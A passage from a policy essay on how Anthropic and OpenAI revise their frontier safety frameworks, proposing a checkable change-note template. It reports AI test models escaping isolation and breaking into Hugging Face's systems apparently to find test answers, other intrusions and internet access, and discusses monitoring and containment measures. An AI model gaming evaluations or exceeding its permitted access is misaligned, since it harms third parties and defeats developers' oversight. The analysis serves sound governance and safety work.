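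thezvi had been sceptical of Risk Reports and wrote in August that he had been wrong. He found almost all of the 186 pages meaningfully new, although his approval assumed that Anthropic wasn't silently omitting the worst. The report also explains changes to the policy at more length than the log does, though its account of version 3.3 came more than two months after the change.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised the February report's reliance on a survey, because earlier METR research had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to similar questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. METR could make these criticisms only because Anthropic had published its reasoning as well as its conclusion that the risk was "very low".

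The February report also soon became outdated. Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6 as its most capable model in a report published with the rewrite on 24 February, but Amodei says it first had Mythos-class models that same month. The statement may have been true when Anthropic wrote it. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models, Version 3.0 requires it to publish, within 30 days, a discussion of how that model affects the analysis. Readers therefore need the updates between reports as well as the reports.

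Successive reports need the same careful comparison as successive policies. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, lists three threat models in the August report, where February's had four. Chemical and biological weapons now share a heading, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have dropped a threat model, but it has renamed the sabotage category "misalignment in high-stakes settings". In version 3.0, that category included AI systems that someone had deliberately directed towards sabotage. Readers may want to check whether it still does, because "misalignment" usually refers to a model acting against its developer's wishes.

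Ratings can be just as confusing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that report, describes the risk from automated research as staying at "low", but the summary of the February report rated it "very low". Anthropic may have changed the rating between the two reports, since METR expected Anthropic to revise the February text. Saved copies of each version would show whether it did.

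Anthropic still controls what goes into the reports. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes Amodei's admission from September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a report both covers a model that could dramatically accelerate top research teams and contains redactions that prevent readers from judging its conclusions. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

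In September, Anthropic went further and gave outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026). Such evaluators could examine the threat models that Anthropic considered and rejected, which outsiders can't work out from the published criteria. Anthropic could publish much of this information itself by listing the rejected threat models in each Risk Report, with the criterion each one failed. For cyberattacks, one line naming the failed criterion would have given critics a claim they could test.

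## Revisions that follow incidents

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite rested largely on a forecast of how other developers would behave, and outsiders had little evidence to check it against. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced changes prompted by incidents. Incidents leave logs, and sometimes a victim can give a separate account, so these revisions ought to come with better evidence than those based on forecasts.

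### OpenAI's two triggers

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models for hacking ability when they escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had directed them to, and they were apparently looking for the test answers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July. A week later, it promised to review the incident with its Safety Advisory Group and its board's Safety and Security Committee under the Preparedness Framework.

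The second trigger came from tests of Astra. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, and it paused any Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

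In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI promised to revise its Preparedness Framework. It cited both developments and wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework. The new version would bring together the safeguards for training and deployment, and better reflect what future models can do and where they operate. OpenAI did not say which thresholds or risk categories would change, or when.

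Chief executive Sam Altman was blunter when he told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI was slowing its training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". thezvi, who noted the remark, thought this was perhaps the main reason. The August announcement contains only a hint of it, a reference to "signals" from upcoming models.

The two triggers may also be more closely connected than OpenAI's announcements suggest. OpenAI wrote that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. But *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, reads OpenAI's technical report as showing that an Astra-class model took part in an intrusion into OpenAI's own network on 19 July. That model was not the version meant for release. Both accounts can be true, but the second would matter in judging how urgent the revision was.

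### Announced practice and adopted text

Over the next three months, OpenAI published a good deal about its safety practices.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | Monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Practice |
| 18 August | A revised Preparedness Framework | Promise |
| 1 September | A Critical rating for Astra | Decision under the April 2025 framework |
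| 28 September | A written safety argument before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues | Guidelines, still being introduced |
| 18 November | Frontier training without internet access, and a central system for stopping models | Practice |

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. None of these announcements is a new framework, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one as of early December 2026.

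The Critical rating didn't change any rules, but OpenAI supported it with specific results. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system.

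The September guidelines come closest to draft framework text. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said the company was working on a framework to codify the practices. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's article for a Chinese financial news site, reported that someone from another team must look for holes in the safety argument and write a dissent report, which the training team must answer. The senior leaders who review the argument, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can each veto the training run.

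The dissent report is a promising idea. It would do for training runs what the summary of contrary evidence in OpenAI's 2023 framework did for changes to that framework. But the safety arguments go to internal overseers and auditors, while the public is promised only the findings of investigations into serious incidents.

OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, a month before it published these guidelines. It said the run's new safety and security requirements were in place by then. Outsiders can't tell whether those requirements included a written safety argument or a dissent.

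The difference between practice and adopted text also matters legally. California requires developers to publicly justify a material change to a legal framework, but if OpenAI had described a practice only in a blog post, it could abandon that practice without giving such a justification.

### The assumption that failed

OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. This rule makes sense if models below Critical become seriously dangerous only once people outside the company can use them.

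The main model in the July incident was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. OpenAI later called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so the July model had not been designated Critical and the framework's rule on development had not applied to it.

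The incident also arose from the kind of testing that the framework calls for. To measure the most a model can do, OpenAI runs hacking tests without the filters that protect its released products, and it was relying on isolation to contain the models. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the filters and other safeguards on its products would have prevented the incident. But with those in place, it would have been measuring the safeguards as well as the model.

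The threat model's assumptions about the route to harm and the threat actor therefore need to change. The harm came through a test instead of a released or stolen model, and no person was misusing the model. The incident is weaker evidence for changing the assumptions about severity. The intrusion fell far short of the framework's definition of severe harm, so OpenAI could still argue that models below Critical can't cause *severe* harm during development. That argument would be fragile, because the damage was limited partly by what the models happened to be looking for.

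The capability threshold may also need review. The July models broke into Hugging Face's production systems while pursuing a goal of their own, which seems very similar to the second way of reaching Critical. OpenAI might answer that Hugging Face was not a "hardened" target, or that many agents pooled their work. OpenAI should state in its change note whether the main model had reached Critical. The company needs earlier tests if it had, and a lower threshold or stronger rules for High models if it hadn't.

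OpenAI has come close to naming the assumption that failed. In August it wrote that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs, "which we considered the highest-risk workloads". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had not monitored the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model.

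OpenAI made the clearest statement in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports OpenAI's view that the incident showed isolation alone can't contain highly capable models. OpenAI also said that research can be riskier than release because the models haven't finished their safety training, researchers sometimes run them in far larger groups than customers do, and much of what the models do in training happens without a person watching.

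These reasons contradict the idea that danger mostly begins at release. But OpenAI presented them as reasons for better safeguards, and did not say in any of these statements that its framework had been too late in requiring safeguards during development. Its separate legal framework has a similar gap, because it covers models that OpenAI has released, and internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk comes from getting around oversight.

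The evidence for the new monitoring and isolation is still far better than usual. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 37-page report by the company and a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Some findings are specific enough to test. For example, the hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. This supports OpenAI's explanation that impossible tasks helped push the models towards cheating, which other researchers can check by giving their own models impossible tasks.

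The reason for monitoring such tests therefore gets an evidence grade of 4. The promised framework can't be graded until there is a text. The outside evidence is also incomplete because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. Outsiders depend mostly on OpenAI's own account of why that happened and of the events of 19 July.

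### Anthropic's corrected estimates

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised two risk ratings from "very low" to "low", one for misaligned models in high-stakes settings and one for known types of chemical and biological weapons. The weapons rating was a correction of the one published in February. Neither change affected a threshold, although Anthropic had rewritten its thresholds for novel weapons and automated research in the same period.

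The weapons correction followed Anthropic's discovery of the 133 million unfiltered contractor chats. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access during the eleven-month gap. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so nobody could have found a suspicious conversation without checking the raw transcripts. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers covered by Anthropic's lower weapons threshold.

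Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from exercises in which people were deliberately trying to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

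Anthropic supported this change with good evidence, although the policy's wording stayed the same. Its note gives the old and new ratings, the dates of the fault, the number of people affected and the result of each stage of the search. Anthropic also identified its mistake, writing that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". OpenAI's account of its framework has no similar statement. Readers of Anthropic's note can see that the threat model was wrong about the route to harm and ask whether the correction is big enough.

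The correction gets a 4. Anthropic's claim that the gap very probably did no harm would get only a 3, because outsiders can't read the transcripts and the count of 62 depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic could make the claim easier to check by planting known harmful requests among the transcripts and publishing the share that Sonnet 5 finds.

The misalignment rating has weaker support. Anthropic attributed the increase to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, but added that its own arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low. It raised the rating because it had become less certain, which is a sensible response to surprising news. Outsiders can also dispute how far behaviour in hacking tests predicts behaviour elsewhere, so the explanation gets a 3. It is harder to check why the added uncertainty justified a rating of "low" rather than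 something higher.

Anthropic also published a review of the draft by Claude Mythos 5, which had access to internal messages, documents and code. The review called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an especially informative incident. It also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the misalignment rating. These criticisms give outsiders useful questions to ask, although a company's own model is not an independent reviewer. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and published the report without addressing them in more detail.

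### What incidents leave out

A developer that revises its rules after an incident tends to correct the failure it has just seen. For example, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that OpenAI had reduced that behaviour under those conditions.

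Less than three weeks after OpenAI published those results, a research model gained limited internet access by a different route. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. In August, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, though this alert may have had a lower priority.

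OpenAI's guidelines, published eight days later, call for an automatic pause when staff leave a priority alert unacknowledged for too long. That might not have helped on 20 September, because someone responded quickly. The practice described in November does cover that case, because a job now stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI is clearly learning, given that almost eight weeks passed in the summer between the first unauthorised internet access and the security alert that exposed the problem. However, it has been adding rules in response to individual failures.

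Developers also have to recognise an incident before they can learn from it. Some OpenAI staff saw unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. Anthropic's earliest incident of this kind, in April, went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to the company published by the Office of Rep. Casar. Anthropic started reviewing its test transcripts two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Publishing an incident can therefore also improve other companies' threat models, but OpenAI and Anthropic could have revised theirs earlier if they had understood what was already in their records.

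Relying on incidents to revise a threat model works least well for rare, enormous harms. Suppose that Anthropic's search would have caught every contractor who wanted a biological weapon, and that it found none among 50,000. The true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 50,000 (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence), which would be 600 people among 10 million users. The real figure could be higher or lower because the contractors were not a random sample of users. Still, a year without a known attack is poor evidence that a model is safe to offer without filters.

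For some dangers, the first clear incident could be the catastrophe itself. A developer can't, for example, wait for a pandemic to find out whether its biological threshold was too high. One of the outside investigators of the July attack, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

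Forecasts have to cover these cases, and the Astra decision shows that they can be useful. OpenAI had defined the Critical threshold more than a year before it thought a model might reach it, so it had a rule ready when the test results came in and paused work within a day. It had much better evidence of danger for the July model, but only after the damage had occurred.

Developers can learn more from an incident by stating the failed assumption in general terms and looking for other places where they rely on it. If isolation can't be trusted to contain a model during hacking tests, OpenAI should also ask what it relies on when it tests biological abilities with safeguards off. Anthropic partly did this when it concluded that its contractor gap made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. It also said it disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would check for the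 same ones.

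## Writing a change note that can be checked

Anthropic explained the correction to its weapons risk rating in enough detail for outsiders to question it, and a developer could explain a revised threshold in the same way. For most revisions, the nine fields in this template would fit on a page or two.

| Field | What the developer writes | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Both version numbers, the effective date and a link to a redline | To catch changes that the note leaves out |
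| Wording | The old and new text in full, with footnotes | Footnotes often contain the exact definitions |
| Part of the threat model | Whether the risk category, threat actor, capability, baseline, route to harm or severity changed, and in which direction | One revision can make a threshold harder to reach in one respect and easier in another |
| Kind of reason | New evidence, experience with the policy, clarification, or competition and cost | Each kind calls for different evidence |
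| Evidence for | Results and arguments, with links to fixed copies | To test the reason |
| Evidence against | The best contrary findings, and why the developer went ahead anyway | The developer usually knows them better than outsiders do |
| Models affected | The verdict on each current model under both wordings | To see the practical effect |
| People | Who proposed, reviewed and approved the change, and what any dissenters objected to | To see whether anyone without a stake in the next launch examined it |
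| Reversal | A finding that would lead the developer to restore the old text | To hold the developer to its reasoning later |

Much of this comes from two older practices, one in American intelligence and one in nuclear power.

### How intelligence analysts explain a change

People who relied on last year's intelligence assessment need to know why this year's is different. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, sets rules for this in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. Analysts are supposed to state whether a major judgment is new, consistent with earlier published analysis or a change from it. The explanation can be short, but it should avoid "boilerplate language" and make clear what new information or different reasoning led to the judgment. Anthropic's reason, "to better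 track the threat model of concern", would fail this standard because a developer could give it for revising any threshold.

The fields for contrary evidence, dissent and reversal also have counterparts in the directive. Under it, analysts should acknowledge significant information that contradicts their judgment and tell readers about serious disagreements between agencies. They should also separate facts from assumptions, explain what would follow if an assumption proved wrong and, where appropriate, identify signs that would change their conclusion.

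The directive's rule on independence is harder to apply. It prohibits analysts from letting a preference for a particular policy influence their judgment. An AI developer judges the danger, chooses the policy and would be burdened by a strict one, so it can't be independent in this sense. It can at least write its judgment of the danger separately from its policy decision. A reader could then accept the claim "We now think novices gain little from our models" but reject the decision "we will stop testing novices."

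Intelligence agencies also have internal checks that a template can't provide. They must regularly review their products against the standards, and analysts can take complaints about bias or political pressure to an ombuds, an independent official within ODNI.

### How nuclear operators record a change

Under 10 CFR 50.59, *Changes, tests, and experiments* (eCFR), the operator of an American nuclear plant can make many changes without asking its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The operator needs approval first if the change alters the technical specifications in its licence or meets any of eight criteria. These include more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident the operator has already analysed, and the possibility of a different type of accident.

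An operator that makes a change without NRC approval must keep a written evaluation showing why approval wasn't needed. At least every 24 months, it must send the NRC a brief description of each of these changes and a summary of the evaluation. It must keep records of changes to the plant itself until the licence ends.

AI developers can revise their frameworks without a regulator's approval, so it seems reasonable to expect them to give a written basis for their changes too. The nuclear rule is also useful because it covers methods of analysis as well as equipment. An operator that alters part of a method in its safety report generally needs approval unless the results are "conservative or essentially the same". The change note's field for affected models applies the same idea to thresholds. A developer that replaces one test with another should run both and publish any difference in the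 verdicts.

Small changes can also add up. In its guidance on the rule, NRC (2001) instructs operators considering a change to take into account everything they have changed since they last updated their safety report. Anthropic revised its automated research threshold in versions 3.1 and 3.4, so a good note on version 3.4 would have compared the new text with both version 3.0 and version 3.3.

However, the operator in a nuclear evaluation has to explain only why it didn't need permission, not why it wanted the change, so the rule offers no model for the fields on reasons. The rule also relies on a detailed safety report that describes particular accidents. AI frameworks have no equivalent, which makes "more than a minimal increase" in risk much harder to apply. The reporting interval is also far too long, given that Anthropic published eight versions of its policy in the 24 months to July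 2026.

### METR's sample log

METR's example framework is a closer model. It requires the entry that the EU code calls for, a dated log entry that gives reasons, and also approval from the people responsible for risk oversight and for independent assurance. METR's log of its own edits links each new version to a line-by-line comparison with the previous one, which any developer could do with almost no effort.

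METR explains some changes in that log but not others. In August 2025, it made its thresholds for cyberattacks, weapons and AI research more specific because the EU code requires measurable ones. Anyone can check this against the code. In the next item, METR records that it replaced a threshold for deceptive alignment with one for sabotage, but doesn't explain why. METR also dated its latest update 18 November 2025 on the title page and 26 November in the log.

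The log has no place for contrary evidence, affected models, dissent or conditions for reversal. METR hardly needs these because it is editing a template and has no models to release. A developer that adopted the format would have to add them.

### Anthropic's version 3.3 entry, rewritten

Anthropic explained the new threshold for novel weapons in a single clause in its log and repeated that clause on its updates page. Two days after the change took effect, it gave a better account in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, with the old and new wording side by side. But few people would look for a policy change in a 244-page document about a model. Even Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents closely, wrote in *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* that he hadn't noticed version 3.3 until he read about it in the system card.

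The table fills in the template from published facts, with the two wordings shortened.

| Field | Entry | Can outsiders fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.2 to 3.3, effective 26 May 2026, with a redline on the updates page | Yes |
| Old wording | Models that can "significantly help threat actors" obtain and use weapons with potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | Yes |
| New wording | Models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce, world-leading specialists on a well-resourced team, for weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more | Yes |
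| Part of the threat model | Capability: harder to reach. Severity and baseline: easier to reach | Yes |
| Kind of reason | A revision according to the log, a clarification according to the system card | Partly |
| Evidence for | Anthropic's statement that scarce expertise is currently the main barrier to novel weapons | Partly |
| Evidence against | Anthropic's uncertainty about how much models speed up weapons work by people who already have expertise | Partly |
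| Models affected | Claude Mythos Preview: below both thresholds. Claude Opus 4.8: below the new one, with no separate verdict on the old | Partly |
| People: proposal and approval | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Only the standard procedure |
| People: review and dissent | Unknown | No |
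| Reversal | Unknown | No |

Outsiders can find out what changed, but not much about why. Anthropic could probably fill in the remaining fields in an afternoon, since its staff must know who reviewed the change and what they said.

The entry on affected models relies on Anthropic's statement that its earlier arguments for why models hadn't crossed the old threshold would also apply to the new one. That statement covers models Anthropic had already assessed, but not a later model that stays below the new threshold and might have crossed the old one. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, another outside critique, raises this objection about Opus 4.8.

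For that model, the gap is probably harmless. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview below the old threshold because of its weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment and sorting good hypotheses from bad, and it considered Opus 4.8 weaker overall. Opus 4.8 did beat Mythos Preview on one part of a test of evading DNA screening, and it was slightly better at predicting how RNA sequences would function (0.786 against 0.768). Neither result suggests better scientific judgment, but Anthropic ran only automated tests on Opus 4.8, not the expert exercises that might have revealed an improvement.

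The comparison with Mythos Preview can't show whether the revision made any difference for stronger models. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached only the lower weapons threshold and came to a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5. A sentence on how each would have been classified under the old wording would show whether the new wording changed the result.

Anthropic did something similar for one test in the same system card. It added two new scores to an RNA design exercise because they distinguished better between recent models. The new scores changed the models' ranking, but Anthropic kept applying its existing warning marks to the old scores for consistency with earlier cards. It could likewise report results against a revised threshold while still applying the old one for at least one round of assessments.

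Mowshowitz similarly hoped that Anthropic would state explicitly when a model crossed the old threshold but not the new one, even if the company decided that this was fine. His request is a good one, although he was wrong to call the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass, because it also covers less severe weapons.

He also suggested, as a thought experiment, that a well-funded state might succeed with only second-tier virologists. The reversal field could be based on this suggestion. If independent experts studied past weapons programmes and concluded that top specialists were not the main barrier, Anthropic would have a good reason to restore a broader test. Anthropic may have a better condition in mind, but it hasn't published one with the change.

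### Secrecy and legal risk

If a developer revealed which stage of a weapons project its expert testers couldn't complete, attackers would know where to concentrate their efforts. The developer can instead publish only its conclusion and let a reviewer with the necessary clearance confirm the basis for it. Most of the template isn't sensitive, so the developer should redact only the sensitive fields.

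METR's example framework adds a useful check to California's redaction rules by requiring the developer to show everything it removes to an independent expert, who comments on whether the removal was appropriate. Anthropic goes further with its Risk Reports, asking outside reviewers whether any redacted material bears on their disagreements with the company. When a developer revises a threshold, a reviewer could state publicly whether the redacted evidence supports the stated reason and whether the developer left out anything important that counts against it.

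The public would still have to trust the reviewer. Few people know enough about biological weapons to do this work, and it may be hard to find one with no ties to the developer. Even so, a named expert who risks their reputation on the answer is better than no check.

Lawyers may also prefer a vague note, since a specific one gives regulators and investors more to challenge. That risk is real because California and New York ban misleading statements, but a developer can more easily show that a statement was reasonable and made in good faith if it published its reasons at the time.

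Careful wording also makes a change note easier to check. Under ODNI's directive, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent, and analysts must not put a probability and their level of confidence in the same sentence. A developer could write that novices are likely to fail at a certain stage, then say in a separate sentence that it has low confidence in this because few people took part in the trial. If novices later succeeded, the forecast would have been wrong but honest. Calling a revision a clarification is arguably riskier, because anyone with the old and new texts can test the claim.

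The note should describe employees' objections without identifying who made them, because employees may keep quiet if they expect their names to appear in a lawsuit.

### Small edits and frozen mistakes

A typo correction doesn't need all nine fields. A redline and a short label are enough if the new text clearly couldn't change a model's status, a required safeguard, or a duty to test or publish. If there is some doubt, the developer can add a borderline case and show that the old and new rules give the same result. Version 3.3 also changed some terminology, and a redline would be enough for that. Its new approach to updates between Risk Reports needs the old and new wording and a reason, but probably not an analysis of the threat model.

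A more serious worry is that developers will keep bad thresholds because they can't prove them wrong. Many early thresholds were guesses, and it would be strange to require more evidence to drop one than developers had when they adopted it.

In nuclear regulation, for example, an operator may need a licence amendment to use a more realistic method of analysis simply because it differs from the one in the safety report. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC proposed in July 2026 to relax this requirement for operators with an approved programme for validating their methods. It would also let operators use estimates of accident probability to show that a change adds little risk. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the wider package would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The proposal seems to have still been pending in late October,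 when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported that a different rule was the first major reactor change the NRC had finalised under the same executive order.

But nuclear operators face this delay because they need permission, and a developer using the template does not. It can write "none" under evidence and explain that the old threshold had no better support. The note would get a low evidence grade, but readers would know how little evidence supported the change. ODNI's directive likewise tells analysts to explain their changes and not to be unduly constrained by earlier judgments.

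The template could still discourage some useful corrections, because listing the evidence against your own decision is uncomfortable. This does the most harm when a threshold is too lenient and models are close to it. A developer that wants to tighten a rule quickly should therefore do so first and complete the note afterwards.

### Common faults

- The reason only restates the change, as in "to better track the threat model".
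- A link leads to a page the developer can edit, instead of a dated copy.
- The developer calls the change a clarification, but a borderline model gets a different verdict.
- The reasons appear only in a system card, a blog post or an employee's personal essay.
- One reason covers several changes but explains only some of them.
- The evidence shows that current models are weak, not that the old threshold was wrong.
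- The developer compares the two wordings only for models that neither would catch.
- The log and the document give different dates.
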